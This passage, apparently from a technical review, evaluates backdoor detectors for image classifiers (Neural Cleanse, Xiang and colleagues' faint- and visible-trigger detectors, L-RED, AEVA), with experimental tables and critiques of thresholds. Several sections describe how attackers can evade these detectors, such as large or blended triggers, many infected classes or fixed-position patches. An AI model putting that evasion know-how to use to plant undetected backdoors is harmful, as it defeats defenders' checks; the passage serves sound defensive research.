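The 23 flagged classes then need another explanation, because the same type of network, trained on the same people without the backdoor, had none. Training with poisoned pictures may have made some other classes easier to reach, or the spread of the masks may vary between trained networks. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it used only one model of each kind. The count also depends on the search, since the shortened version flagged only nine clean classes in the same infected model.

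Wang and colleagues do not consider these flags a problem in practice. They argue that the flagged classes are more vulnerable than the others, which is useful for users to know, and that repairing them lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. This is a fair answer for someone who intends to repair the model anyway, but it does not help someone who wants to know which person an attacker tried to impersonate, because only one of the 24 flagged classes in YouTube Face was the target.

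### Recovered triggers and real ones

The search also produces a candidate trigger. Every recovered trigger succeeded more than 97.5% of the time on test pictures. Some resembled the real trigger more closely than others, depending on the attack.

| Model | Norm of real trigger | Norm of recovered mask | Recovered as share of real | Overlap of most important neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.0 | 75% | 0.81 |
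| GTSRB | 16 | 14.7 | 92% | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.8 | 91% | 0.58 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171 | 30% | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311 | 9% | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574 | 16% | 0.12 |

In the four BadNets models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the white square and looked roughly like it, though some pixels were missing and, in the colour models, many were not white. Wang and colleagues explain that the network may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colour, and that the penalty on the mask removes pixels the backdoor does not need. In PubFig, more than two thirds of the square was unnecessary.

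The two Trojan masks differed from the real triggers in position and appearance. The square's mask was at least ten times smaller than the original trigger and the watermark's was only about six times smaller, though Wang and colleagues describe both as at least ten times smaller.

The last column of the table compares which neurons the two triggers activate. Wang and colleagues listed the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most for each trigger, then divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The Trojan values of 0.10 and 0.12 mean that the recovered trigger reaches the target class largely through different neurons from the original. Wang and colleagues explain this difference by proposing that the Trojan Attack also disturbs neurons it did not target, so many different patterns can set off the backdoor, and the search finds the smallest.

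Detection is easier because the search doesn't have to reproduce the whole trigger. A mask of 311 pixels, about 0.6% of the picture, was enough, while a mask covering the full trigger's 7% would be much harder to recognise as an outlier. However, the recovered trigger may mislead someone who wants to know what the attacker's trigger looks like.

The recovered trigger can still help repair the model. In their most successful method, unlearning, Wang and colleagues took a sample of 10% of the original training set, or all of it for PubFig. They stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of the images, kept the correct labels and trained the model on the sample once. The real trigger's success rate fell to 6.7% or less in all six models, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. They report that the amount of data generally made little difference. Training on clean images alone left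 the success rate above 93% in the four BadNets models. Removing the neurons that respond to the recovered trigger worked well on the BadNets models but poorly on Trojan Square, where the real trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time after they removed 30% of the neurons.

### Larger triggers

Wang and colleagues then tested five kinds of backdoor that might defeat the method. One kind, which changed the trigger's shape or pattern, caused no difficulty. When they replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels, the method detected the backdoor in all four BadNets tasks. It also detected triangles and chequerboards on GTSRB.

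Trigger size was a more serious obstacle. On GTSRB, Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square in steps from 4 × 4 pixels to 16 × 16, a quarter of the picture. The recovered mask grew with it, and once the square was larger than 14 × 14, the mask was no longer unusually small. The limit varies between tasks because it depends on how large a mask the uninfected classes need. The method could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the picture in YouTube Face but only 18% in MNIST. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of classes, since moving every picture into one class takes a larger change when the model has more classes.

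They reply that people can easily see a large trigger, although they accept that attackers may find ways to make one less obvious. This reply is weak because it assumes that somebody looks at the pictures, which is unlikely when a camera feeds a classifier automatically. A large trigger also need not look suspicious. In later experiments in the same dissertation, Yao found that large objects such as sunglasses and scarves worked well as triggers for face recognition.

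An attacker can also increase the mask norm by blending a faint pattern into the whole image. The faint 32 × 32 mask described earlier has a norm of about 205, slightly more than the 196 of a 14 × 14 square. Such a trigger escapes detection only if no much smaller mask activates the same backdoor, but one sometimes does, as with the Trojan models. Yao summarizes the limits of detection by saying that it "does not work well on large triggers".

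### Several infected classes, or several triggers for one

If an attacker gives each of several classes its own trigger, small masks become less unusual. On GTSRB, detection became very difficult once more than eight of the 43 classes had a backdoor, which is far below the theoretical breakdown point of 21 classes. Wang and colleagues could detect up to 24 infected classes out of 65 in PubFig and up to 375 out of 1,283 in YouTube Face.

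Whether an attacker can exploit this depends on the task. In MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig, the network could learn a separate trigger for every class without losing accuracy, so an attacker could exceed the limit with no visible drawback. In YouTube Face, the average attack success rate fell noticeably once more than about 200 classes had a trigger. Detection still worked with 375 infected classes, so an attacker would have to accept less reliable triggers to evade it.

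Wang and colleagues reply that only the outlier test fails in these cases, while the search still works. In the GTSRB models, it recovered the correct trigger for every infected class, and every infected class had a smaller mask than any uninfected one. They suggest that a cautious user inspect the recovered triggers by eye, which is sound advice for a model with 43 classes and patches that look artificial. Inspection is much less practical with 1,283 classes, and after a Trojan Attack the recovered mask may not look like the attacker's trigger. Because the gap between infected and uninfected classes is clear, another remedy could be to test for two groups of masks instead of single outliers, though this would also fail if every class had a backdoor.

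Neural Cleanse also suggests repairing every class without first deciding which ones are infected. In a GTSRB model with a trigger for each of its 43 classes, this reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%. Repairing every class makes the model safer but doesn't establish whether it had a backdoor.

An attacker can also train a model to respond to several triggers for the same target class. Wang and colleagues tested nine such triggers on GTSRB, each a white 4 × 4 square in a different position, and each succeeded more than 90% of the time. One run of Neural Cleanse found and repaired only one of them. After three rounds of detection and repair, each had a success rate below 5%.

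Repeated repair works well here because having several triggers does not hide the infected class. The class's mask has to be no larger than its smallest trigger, however many others there are. However, a user may repair the model only once and wrongly consider it safe. Three rounds weakened all nine squares, so unlearning one probably weakened others too, since they had the same shape and colour. Nine triggers with nothing in common might need a round each.

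### Triggers limited to some source classes

A trigger that affects only certain source classes gives the search no shortcut for the others, so the target class may not stand out.

In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran the original Neural Cleanse code, with the threshold of 2, on 1,376 GTSRB models, each with a trigger meant to redirect a single source class. It flagged the true target in 89 models (6.5%) and flagged 3,096 of the 57,792 clean classes (5.4%), so it was hardly more likely to flag a target class than a clean one.

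Wang and colleagues propose to fix this by running a separate search for each pair of classes. This restores the bound because the search for the right pair uses only pictures from the affected source class. It worked on the one MNIST model they tried, which had a backdoor for a single pair.

MNIST has 90 ordered pairs of classes, and YouTube Face has more than 1.6 million. At 14.6 seconds per search, searching every pair in YouTube Face would take about 278 days on one graphics card. Shen and colleagues put the time for a single ImageNet model, with 1,000 classes, at two weeks even on newer hardware. Wang and colleagues write that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce the extra computation from a factor of N, the number of classes, to a factor of log N, which would bring YouTube Face down to a few days. But they did not test the algorithm, and Yao's dissertation omits the claim.

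It is hard to see how such an algorithm would find the affected class. The obvious version would split the source classes into two halves, run the search on each, and continue with the half that needs the smaller mask. But as long as that half contains many unaffected classes, the mask still has to move inputs from all of them to the target label, and the single affected class makes little difference to the mask's size.

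Testing pairs also creates more chances for false alarms. If the scores were normally distributed, about 41 of the 1,806 pairs in a clean GTSRB model would fall below -2. Similar classes cause further false alarms. In a clean TrojAI model with two similar traffic signs, a small change could turn one into the other, and Neural Cleanse reported a backdoor. Shen and colleagues therefore search in both directions. Two similar classes should need only a small mask either way, while a backdoor normally makes only the direction towards its target easy. When they added this check to their own detector, its accuracy in the second to fourth rounds of the competition rose from 75–80% to 89–91%.

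## Perceptual-based detection: how small or how visible a change must be

"Perceptual-based detection" is a loose label, not the established name of one method. The closest documented methods are two detectors from the group of Zhen Xiang, David Miller and George Kesidis at Pennsylvania State University. One looks for triggers too faint for a person to notice, and the other for visible objects that seem natural in the scene, such as sunglasses on a face. The group's review, *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, presents both. Neither detector models human vision. "Perceptible" and "imperceptible" describe the trigger, and in practice a trigger counts as imperceptible if its norm is small.

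The faint-trigger detector calculates a p-value, and the visible-trigger detector compares a misclassification rate with a fixed limit. Neither uses a threshold of -2, and because suspicious scores are unusually high in both, a "below -2" rule makes sense only if someone has first converted the scores. Limits also differ between detectors within a single paper. For example, *SATBA* (2023), an attack paper, reports results for Neural Cleanse and AEVA and applies a limit of 4 to AEVA's index.

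Both detectors search each pair of source and target classes separately so, unlike with Neural Cleanse, the trigger does not have to work on every class.

### The smallest change that redirects a class

An attacker can usually make a network misclassify one picture by making a tiny change tailored to it. A single change that redirects a whole class normally has to be much larger. A backdoor removes this difficulty because its trigger is a small change that works across the class.

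For each source class s and target class t, the faint-trigger detector therefore tries to solve this problem:

minimise ‖v‖, provided that the network assigns at least a share π of the pictures x + v to class t

x stands for the clean pictures of class s, v is the change added to all of them, and ‖v‖ is usually its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Xiang and colleagues set π to 0.8 in their main experiments.

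The search starts with no change. Each step uses gradients to raise the average probability of class t, and the search stops once 80% of the pictures are classified as t. It has no penalty on size, so there is no λ to tune. The change stays fairly small because the search starts from zero and stops early, but it may not be the smallest possible. Steps that are too large can overshoot the 80% mark and inflate the norm.

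Perceptual-based detection can work even when the trigger is strong. Xiang and colleagues trained 25 networks with a chess-board trigger whose norm was 1.2, six times what the attack needed. The search recovered chess-board patterns with an average norm of about 0.10, while the changes needed for class pairs without a backdoor averaged 1.24. The real trigger was about as large as those changes, but a much fainter copy also activated the backdoor, and the detector found the backdoor in all 25 networks.

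Some class pairs need only a small change even without a backdoor. If a network already mistakes a tenth of the cars for trucks, the search has fewer cars left to redirect. To correct for this, the detector can fit a curve to the size of the change and the share of pictures redirected at each step, estimate how large a change would have produced the initial confusion, and add that amount to the norm. Xiang and colleagues concede that two classes can be very similar even though the network seldom confuses them, in which case the correction does nothing and a false alarm remains possible.

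### Setting the threshold from a false-alarm rate

The detector takes the reciprocal of each norm, r = 1/‖v‖, so small changes give large scores. In the chess-board example, a norm of 0.10 gives a score of 10, and a norm of 1.24 gives 0.8. Ten classes produce 90 scores, one for each ordered pair.

If the model has at most one target class, at most nine of these pairs can lead to it. The detector sets aside the nine largest scores and uses the other 81 to estimate what is normal. Since it selected those 81 for being small, an ordinary fit would make the upper tail too short. Xiang and colleagues instead fit the lower part of a Gamma distribution, up to the smallest score they set aside, and then use the complete distribution G to calculate:

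p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K−1))

K is the number of classes, and r_max is the largest score. As in MM-BD, p is the probability that at least one score in a clean model would be at least as large as r_max, but here the exponent counts pairs of classes. The detector reports a backdoor if p is below a threshold θ, normally 0.05.

With ten classes, p falls below 0.05 only if a single clean pair would have less than a 0.057% chance of scoring as high as r_max. With 43 classes, the chance must be below 0.0028%. The requirement becomes stricter as the number of comparisons grows, whereas Neural Cleanse's threshold is fixed.

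When Xiang and colleagues fitted the distribution to all 90 scores instead of setting some aside, the detector found only 44% to 52% of the backdoors in three groups of attacks, down from 92% to 100%. The infected pairs' scores had widened the estimated range of normal scores, so those pairs often no longer stood out as anomalies.

In theory, setting θ to 0.05 produces false alarms on 5% of clean models. This holds if the scores are independent and the Gamma distribution fits them well, including in the part of the tail far beyond most of the 81 scores. Xiang and colleagues tested 25 clean networks and had no false alarms with θ at 0.05, or even at 0.2, where five would be expected. However, the false alarm rate can exceed θ when clean pictures are scarce.

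The threshold no longer gives the false-alarm rate if a developer tunes the rest of the test on known backdoors. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) describes a similar test from a winning entry in the Rayan AI Contest. It leaves out the largest class score, fits an exponential distribution to the others and reports a backdoor if p is below 0.08. The team chose the exponential after trying every distribution in a standard software library, because it best separated clean from backdoored models. That may be a sensible way to build a detector, but it makes 0.08 a tuned setting, not an 8% false-alarm rate.

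### Results on faint triggers

Xiang and colleagues trained four groups of 25 networks on CIFAR-10. In one group, the trigger slightly changed one colour channel of four random pixels. In two others, the trigger was a chess-board pattern that raised half of the pixels by about 1.3 of the 255 brightness levels. The fourth group had no backdoor. The detector had 100 clean pictures per class.

| Group of 25 networks | Faint-trigger detector | Neural Cleanse |
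|---|---|---|
| Four pixels, one source class: detected | 92% | 36% |
| Chess board, one source class: detected | 92% | 16% |
| Chess board, nine source classes: detected | 100% | 100% |
| Clean: wrongly flagged | 0% | 16% |

A detection counts only if the new detector names both the source and the target class, so the figures understate its success with the chess board. It named the correct target in all 25 networks of that group. It raised no false alarms on the clean networks, but because there were only 25 of them, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 11% at the 95% confidence level.

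Neural Cleanse flagged 4 of the 25 clean networks (16%), close to the 21% predicted for ten classes under a normal distribution. Lowering its threshold would not have reliably separated the single-source attacks from clean networks, because the highest anomaly indices of the chess-board models overlapped with those of the clean ones.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Neural Cleanse. Xiang and colleagues fixed λ at 1.5, which they described as the default in Neural Cleanse's published code, but in that code 1.5 is the factor by which λ grows during the search. They also required a trigger to redirect 80% of the pictures instead of 99%. Switching to the L2 norm raised detection of the single-source chess board attack from 16% to 64%, but false alarms rose to 28%. No version tested detected more than 64% of the single-source attacks.

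The faint-trigger detector assumes that the attacker adds the same small change to every picture. Its basic form fails on a patch that replaces pixels, as in BadNets. Xiang and colleagues also tried adding the change to the output of the network's first layer instead of to the picture. This version detected 88% of the four-pixel attacks and all of the chess-board ones, with no false alarms. It also detected patches that replaced pixels and a trigger that multiplied pixel values by 1.02. It therefore depends less on the form of the trigger, although the multiplication test covered only one attack.

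### L-RED: fewer pictures and fewer searches

With K classes and N clean pictures per class, the faint-trigger detector runs K(K−1) searches, one for each ordered pair of classes, on N pictures each. Neural Cleanse runs K searches on (K−1)N pictures each. A single step of every search therefore takes the same total computation in both methods. On the four-pixel networks, the pairwise search took 698 seconds on average and Neural Cleanse took 912.

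N cannot be very small, because a change that redirects five pictures is much easier to find than one that redirects a hundred. With a small N, clean pairs start to look infected. In the four-pixel experiment, detection exceeded 80% with ten pictures per class and levelled off above 25. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and 9,900 ordered pairs, the full procedure takes several days.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *L-RED*, reduce the number of pictures by running one search per target class with the pictures of all other classes together. To avoid assuming that the trigger works on all of them, the search gives each source class a weight. It looks for the smallest change that brings the weighted share of redirected pictures to 90%, and adjusts the weights as it goes:

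weight of class s ∝ exp(q_s / T), where T = −log Q

Here q_s is the share of class s that the current change redirects, and Q is the weighted average of these shares. All weights are equal at the start. When Q is 0.1, T is 2.3, and a class with 30% of its pictures redirected gets only about 1.1 times the weight of a class with 5%. When Q reaches 0.8, T is 0.22, and a class at 90% gets about 15 times the weight of a class at 30%. The search gradually shifts weight to the likely source classes. If it put all the weight on the leading class immediately, it could get stuck on a class that led early by chance but that the trigger doesn't affect.

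Xiang and colleagues tested L-RED on CIFAR-10 using ten clean networks and 60 faint-trigger attacks, 20 each with one, three and nine source classes. They compared it with the pairwise detector and with a version of L-RED that keeps all weights equal, as if every class were a source.

| Detector | Clean pictures per class | Attacks detected, of 60 | False alarms, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise search | 8 | 29 | 3 |
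| One search per target, equal weights | 8 | 37 | 0 |
| L-RED | 8 | 60 | 0 |
| L-RED | 2 | 56 | 1 |

The equal-weight version detected all 20 attacks that had nine source classes but only 4 of the 20 that had one source class. Since it differs from L-RED only in the weights, this is good evidence that the weighting solves the single-source problem for faint triggers.

The pairwise detector's three false alarms also show that its threshold is unreliable. If the false-alarm rate were really 5%, as θ = 0.05 implies, three or more false alarms in ten clean networks would occur only about 1% of the time. The threshold formula doesn't account for the number of pictures, so a user with few of them cannot rely on the nominal rate.

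With eight pictures per class, L-RED took roughly eight to eleven minutes, about as long as the pairwise search. With two, it took two to three minutes. On CIFAR-100, it took less than three hours with one picture per class. L-RED detected the CIFAR-100 attack and one attack each on MNIST, a set of clothing images and GTSRB, and it correctly found no backdoor in a clean network for each dataset. These results are encouraging, but the test was very small. L-RED also produces fewer scores. For ten classes, it fits the Gamma distribution to nine values instead of 81. Xiang and colleagues had earlier criticised Neural Cleanse for the same shortage.

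### A small square for visible triggers

A visible trigger, such as a rainbow or a pair of sunglasses, changes a picture a great deal. Its norm may exceed that of an ordinary change between clean classes, so looking for an unusually small norm no longer helps. For visible triggers, Xiang and colleagues instead fix the size of the change in advance and measure how many pictures it can redirect to another class.

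The detector chooses a small square in the same place in every picture, such as the top left corner. For each pair of source and target classes, it fills the square with the pattern that maximizes the target class's total probability over the source-class pictures. The share of these pictures that the network then assigns to the target class is the maximum achievable misclassification fraction (MAMF). The detector repeats this for several square sizes, averages the results for each pair and reports a backdoor if the highest average exceeds a threshold.

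In the experiments, the square's width ranged from 8% to 22% of the picture's width. On a 32 × 32 picture, that is 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels, less than 5% of the area. With a much larger square, the search could produce a real object of the target class, such as a cat's face, and a clean network would correctly respond to it.

The method depends on the network recognising the trigger anywhere in the picture and from only part of it. The evidence that it recognises the trigger anywhere is strong when the attacker varies the trigger's position during training. In eight of the nine attacks, Xiang and colleagues placed the object at random positions in the test pictures, and the network still assigned 84% to 99% of them to the target class. The evidence that part of the trigger is enough is more mixed. When they cropped the objects to 36% of their size, the success rate fell to between 21% and 73%,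 and it was below half in five of the nine attacks. But the search can do better than a crop because it can draw any pattern in the square, including one that exaggerates the features the network learned.

The nine attacks used five data sets and had one source class each. They included insects beside animals, bullet holes on house numbers, and sunglasses that made a network classify photographs of Barack Obama as Cristiano Ronaldo. Each attack also had a clean network for comparison. Any limit between 0.6 and 0.8 separated the backdoored networks from the clean ones perfectly, and the highest-scoring pair was the correct one in every backdoored network. However, Xiang and colleagues found this range using the same networks on which they report results, and nine of each kind is a small sample. At the 95% confidence level, the true detection rate could be as low as 72% and the false-alarm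 rate as high as 28%.

Neural Cleanse detected only two of the nine attacks, those using a butterfly and a tennis ball as triggers. Both triggers also affected classes other than the intended sources, which made the attacks more like those Neural Cleanse is designed to detect. Xiang and colleagues tuned λ by hand for each attack to favour Neural Cleanse, so poor tuning is less likely to explain the misses than in the experiment with faint triggers. Their own method also detected three attacks that used all nine other classes as sources. These attacks would have suited Neural Cleanse better, but the paper doesn't report its results on them.

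Because the MAMF runs from 0 to 1, the detector can compare it with a fixed limit and does not need most pairs to be clean. In principle, it can therefore handle several infected classes. However, the limit has no associated false-alarm rate, and its meaning depends on the size of the square. For a new data set, Xiang and colleagues suggest choosing the largest square at which some proportion of pairs, such as half, reach a modest MAMF, such as 0.4. This choice again assumes that the typical pair is clean.

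This detector can also raise false alarms when there are fewer than about ten pictures per class, because a small pattern could redirect nearly all of them even in a clean network. Xiang and colleagues recommend a smaller limit for such cases, but this seems to be a mistake, since the detector flags values above the limit and lowering it would add false alarms. Raising the limit or shrinking the square would reduce them. The detector also has no correction for similar classes, and it still searches every pair of classes, which Xiang and colleagues acknowledge is inefficient when there are thousands. They suggest that L-RED's weights could also work for visible triggers but leave this to future research.

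### Triggers that fall between the two detectors

Xiang and colleagues' results suggest an exception to their claim that running both detectors covers every evasive backdoor. When they trained a network with the butterfly always in the bottom left corner, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with the butterfly in that corner and only 4.1% of the time with it in random positions. A search confined to the top left corner would probably miss such a backdoor. They tried searching other corners, but only on a network that had learned the butterfly in varying positions.

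This matters because the standard BadNets trigger is a patch in a fixed position. Xiang and colleagues consider it a poor choice for an attacker, since a simple check of pixel values in the training data could reveal it and a slight shift disables it. But a buyer without the training data cannot run that check, and an attacker who edits digital pictures can place the patch exactly. A defender could repeat the MAMF search in many positions, which would take correspondingly more computation, or use the version of the faint-trigger detector that works on the first layer's output. For a fixed patch that affects every class, Neural Cleanse is a natural choice.

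Triggers that change from picture to picture are a problem for both detectors, as they are for other methods that reconstruct a single trigger. Running several detectors can also raise the false alarm rate. If two tests each flag 5% of clean models, a user who rejects every model flagged by either test could reject up to 10% of clean models.

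## AEVA: detecting a backdoor from output labels alone

Neural Cleanse and the two perceptual detectors need the network's weights, but AEVA (adversarial extreme value analysis) needs only hard-label access, as when a cloud service returns only the predicted class. It searches for small changes that push individual pictures into a class, then checks whether the changes concentrate on very few pixels, as they might if those pixels belong to a trigger.

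### Why labels hide a trigger

With hard-label access, small improvements to a trigger usually have no visible effect. If a better trigger raises the probability of the target class from 2% to 10% in every picture, all the labels stay the same.

It is easy to bring one picture to a decision boundary, where small changes affect the label. But trigger inversion applies the same trigger to many pictures, and Guo and colleagues point out that estimating a gradient from labels would require all of them to be near the target class's boundary. A trigger that brings one picture to the boundary will usually leave others far from it.

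### From one trigger to a change for each picture

Guo and colleagues start by rewriting the trigger equation. They call the product m·Δ μ, which gives:

(1 − m)·x + m·Δ = x + μ − m·x

In this form, the trigger adds μ to the picture and removes the original pixels under the mask. They then drop the last term, m·x. Since pixel values lie between 0 and 1, this changes the picture by at most 1 at each masked position. If C is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in a pixel, it follows that:

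average loss with the trigger ≤ average loss for x + μ, plus C·‖μ‖₀

‖μ‖₀ is the number of non-zero values in μ, which equals the number of masked pixels if the mask contains only zeros and ones. (Black trigger pixels have the value 0 and are not counted, but this should matter little because the search can also darken pixels.) The right-hand side resembles the objective of an ordinary adversarial attack, which looks for a small perturbation that fools a classifier. If a sparse μ makes the right-hand side small, the model has a small trigger. But a model can have a small trigger even if no such μ exists, and for a deep network C may be so large that the inequality is too loose to be useful.

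Minimising the number of non-zero values is computationally very hard, so Guo and colleagues replace that number with the L1 norm, as Neural Cleanse does. The search then minimises ℓ(t, f(x + μ)) + λ·|μ|.

The derivation uses the same μ for all pictures, but the algorithm finds a separate μ for each one. Separate values make it possible to bring every picture to the boundary, but they break the link to the inequality, which requires a shared μ. A tiny change tailored to one picture can fool even a clean network, so the size of the change is weak evidence of a backdoor, and AEVA examines its shape instead.

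### What the two lemmas prove

Guo and colleagues prove two lemmas about where the perturbation ends up. The first is about a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. They train it by least squares on a fixed number of clean examples and a growing number of poisoned ones. As the number of poisoned examples grows without limit, the share of the perturbation outside the trigger area tends to zero:

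‖(1 − m)·μ‖₁ / ‖μ‖₁ → 0

The proof first shows that, with enough poisoned examples, least squares puts nearly all the weight on the trigger's pixels, because in those examples the trigger always appears with the target label while the other pixels vary independently of the label. It then shows that a search starting from zero can only produce a perturbation proportional to these weights, because the gradient of a linear model is always a multiple of its weights. The published proof inverts a matrix that has no inverse when the trigger covers more than one pixel, but keeping the clean examples in the calculation avoids this problem.

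The second lemma is about kernel regression, which classifies a picture by averaging the labels of the training pictures, with a weight of exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²) that falls quickly as pictures become less similar. According to the lemma, the expected perturbation outside the trigger area tends to zero. This is a weaker result, because positive and negative changes can cancel out in an average, while the absolute values AEVA uses cannot. In one case covered by the proof, the search moves every pixel outside the trigger towards its average value in the training data, which brightens dark pixels and darkens bright ones. These changes average to zero even though nearly every picture changes everywhere.

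Neither lemma covers a deep network. Guo and colleagues cite research showing that infinitely wide networks behave like kernel regression, but real networks have finite width, and the theory does not yield the simple kernel used in the lemma. They offer the result only as an aid to understanding. Both lemmas also describe training data in which almost all pictures are poisoned, whereas around 10% were poisoned in the experiments.

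AEVA also relies on a single pixel having an unusually large share of the perturbation, but the lemmas only place the perturbation somewhere within the trigger area. If the perturbation spread evenly over a 4 × 4 trigger, each pixel would have 6.3% of the total, ignoring colour channels. For a 14 × 14 trigger, each would have 0.5%. A larger trigger can therefore produce a lower peak even if the lemmas hold perfectly.

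The case for applying AEVA to deep networks is experimental. Guo and colleagues trained a 44-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a 4 × 4 trigger that succeeded 99.87% of the time. Perturbations towards the infected class had a tall, narrow peak, while those towards an uninfected class were more spread out. The researchers call this peak the "adversarial singularity phenomenon".

### How AEVA computes a score

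To score class t, AEVA uses 40 clean pictures from each of the other classes and 40 from t itself. It first moves each picture x to the boundary of class t by mixing it with a picture x_t from that class:

(1 − α)·x + α·x_t

At α = 0 this is the original picture, and at α = 1 it is the picture from class t. A binary search finds a value in between at which the label changes. Ten steps locate that value to within 0.001.

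AEVA then adds 200 different patterns of faint random noise to the mixed picture, one at a time. For each pattern, it records +1 if the network's label is t and −1 if it is any other class. It estimates the gradient by multiplying each pattern by its recorded value and averaging the products.

To see why this works, consider a simplified example in which each noise pattern raises or lowers every pixel by one unit. If raising a corner pixel produces class t in 90 of 100 trials and lowering it does so in 10 of 100, the average for that pixel is 0.8. A pixel with no influence averages zero, give or take about 0.07. Far from the boundary, all 200 results would be the same and the average would contain no information about the gradient. AEVA also subtracts the mean result from each result, which reduces the random error.

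This estimate comes from HopSkipJumpAttack, a method by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright for fooling classifiers using only their output labels. They proved that the estimate's expected direction approaches the true gradient's as the noise becomes fainter. A single estimate is still rough, because AEVA uses only 200 labels to estimate the effects of all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture.

AEVA uses these estimates to search for a small perturbation that puts the picture in class t. To control the perturbation's L1 norm, it divides each estimated gradient by that gradient's L1 norm. This sets the length of a step without changing its direction, so it does not by itself make the perturbation sparse. Any peak must therefore come mainly from how the network responds to the pixels.

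AEVA then turns the perturbations into one score per class. It takes the absolute values of each perturbation, scales them to sum to 1 and records the largest as the picture's "adversarial peak". The highest peak among the 40 pictures of a source class is the global adversarial peak (GAP) for that class. AEVA sums these values over all source classes to get the score for class t. It then calculates each class's anomaly index from the median and MAD of the scores, and flags a class if its index is above +4.

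### Scores from two infected models

*Detecting Backdoors in Black-box Neural Networks via Adversarial Extreme Value Analysis*, the page that accompanies Guo, Li and Liu's (2022) code, gives the scores for a CIFAR-10 model whose first class is infected.

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.145 | 0.082 | 0.061 | 0.065 | 0.062 | 0.065 | 0.053 | 0.069 | 0.093 | 0.074 |
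| Signed index | 8.4 | 1.6 | -0.6 | -0.2 | -0.6 | -0.3 | -1.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

The infected class stands out. Class 9 is clean but has an index of 2.7, so a threshold of 2 would have flagged it as well. In a second model with a scattered trigger, the infected class had an index of 10.5 and the highest clean class had 1.6.

The raw scores are not comparable between the two models. The clean classes in the second model scored between 0.163 and 0.207, all higher than the infected class in the first model. A single cutoff for both models would therefore fail, so AEVA has to compare classes within the same model.

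Summing over the source classes also makes AEVA less sensitive to triggers that redirect only one of them. In the first model, the infected class scored 0.078 above the median. If all nine source classes contributed equally to this excess, a trigger that worked on only one of them would add about 0.009. With the same median and MAD, the index would be about 0.9, far below the threshold.

### Why AEVA takes the highest of many peaks

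A single picture is often not enough to detect the backdoor. Guo and colleagues computed 1,000 perturbations for infected and uninfected classes and compared their peaks. About 47% of the peaks for infected classes were within the range of those for uninfected classes. They explain that some pictures are easy to push into the target class without the trigger, so the perturbation doesn't have to concentrate in the trigger's area.

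Taking the highest peak from several pictures makes a miss less likely. If each picture has a 47% chance of staying within the clean range, the chance that all six do is 0.47⁶, or about 1%. Guo and colleagues conclude that six pictures would identify an infected class 99% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the pictures are independent. This is reasonable for random pictures tested on the same network, but the 47% comes from experiments with one kind of network and a 4 × 4 trigger, and it could differ for another network. Suppose that each picture has a 7% chance of staying within the clean range in half of all infected models, and an 87% chance in the other half. The average is still 47%, but six pictures would miss the backdoor in about 22% of the models, nearly all of them from the second half. Testing more pictures helps little on a network whose backdoor seldom produces a peak.

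The clean range is not fixed either, because testing more pictures also raises the highest peak among the clean classes. Guo and colleagues accept that a higher limit would require more pictures from the infected class. In the scores from their code, the range can also shift considerably between models. AEVA's final decision uses the anomaly index instead of this limit, so the 1% is not the detector's miss rate.

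With 40 pictures, the same formula would give a miss rate of less than one in a trillion. In the main experiment, which used 40 pictures from every class, AEVA gave the wrong answer for 8 of 60 CIFAR-10 models with a BadNets backdoor. For some of these 8, it may have found the infected class but also flagged a clean one. Even so, 8 errors in 60 are far too many for the formula to be a useful guide to the detector's accuracy.

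### Tests on 1,440 models

Guo and colleagues trained 240 infected and 240 clean models on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels. Each infected model had one target class. On each data set, they infected 60 models with each of four attacks: BadNets with an opaque 4 × 4 square, a "watermark" attack with a faint square of the same size, the label-consistent attack by Turner and colleagues, and an "invisible" attack with a less noticeable trigger.

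The table shows the share of models that AEVA classified correctly. For an infected model, this means flagging the target class and no other.

| Data set | BadNets | Faint square | Label-consistent | Invisible | Clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.3% | 100% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 96.7% | 100% | 93.3% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

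These are good results for a detector that uses only output labels, and the sample is much larger than the six infected models in the original Neural Cleanse experiments. But the models used only five architectures from two families, ResNet and DenseNet, a range that *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a paper on a rival detector, criticises as too limited. In a smaller test of other trigger shapes on TinyImageNet, AEVA correctly classified 90% to 93% of the models. It also detected all ten CIFAR-10 models with scattered triggers.

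Of the 240 clean models for each dataset, AEVA wrongly flagged 11 on CIFAR-10 (4.6%), six on CIFAR-100 (2.5%) and two on TinyImageNet (0.8%). If the scores were normally distributed with a known spread, a threshold of 4 would flag about 0.03%, 0.3% and 0.6% respectively. The TinyImageNet rate is close to this prediction, but the CIFAR-10 rate is more than a hundred times the predicted rate. A MAD calculated from CIFAR-10's ten scores is much less reliable than one from TinyImageNet's 200, which could explain much of the difference.

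Guo and colleagues chose the threshold of 4 using infected and clean models that are not in the table. A buyer with one unfamiliar model cannot do this, and the false-alarm rate at the same threshold can be quite different on another data set.

The AEVA paper also reports results for Neural Cleanse and DL-TND, two detectors that use the network's weights. The next table gives the AUROC for the BadNets models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen infected model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

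| Data set | AEVA | Neural Cleanse | DL-TND |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.930 | 0.976 | 0.999 |
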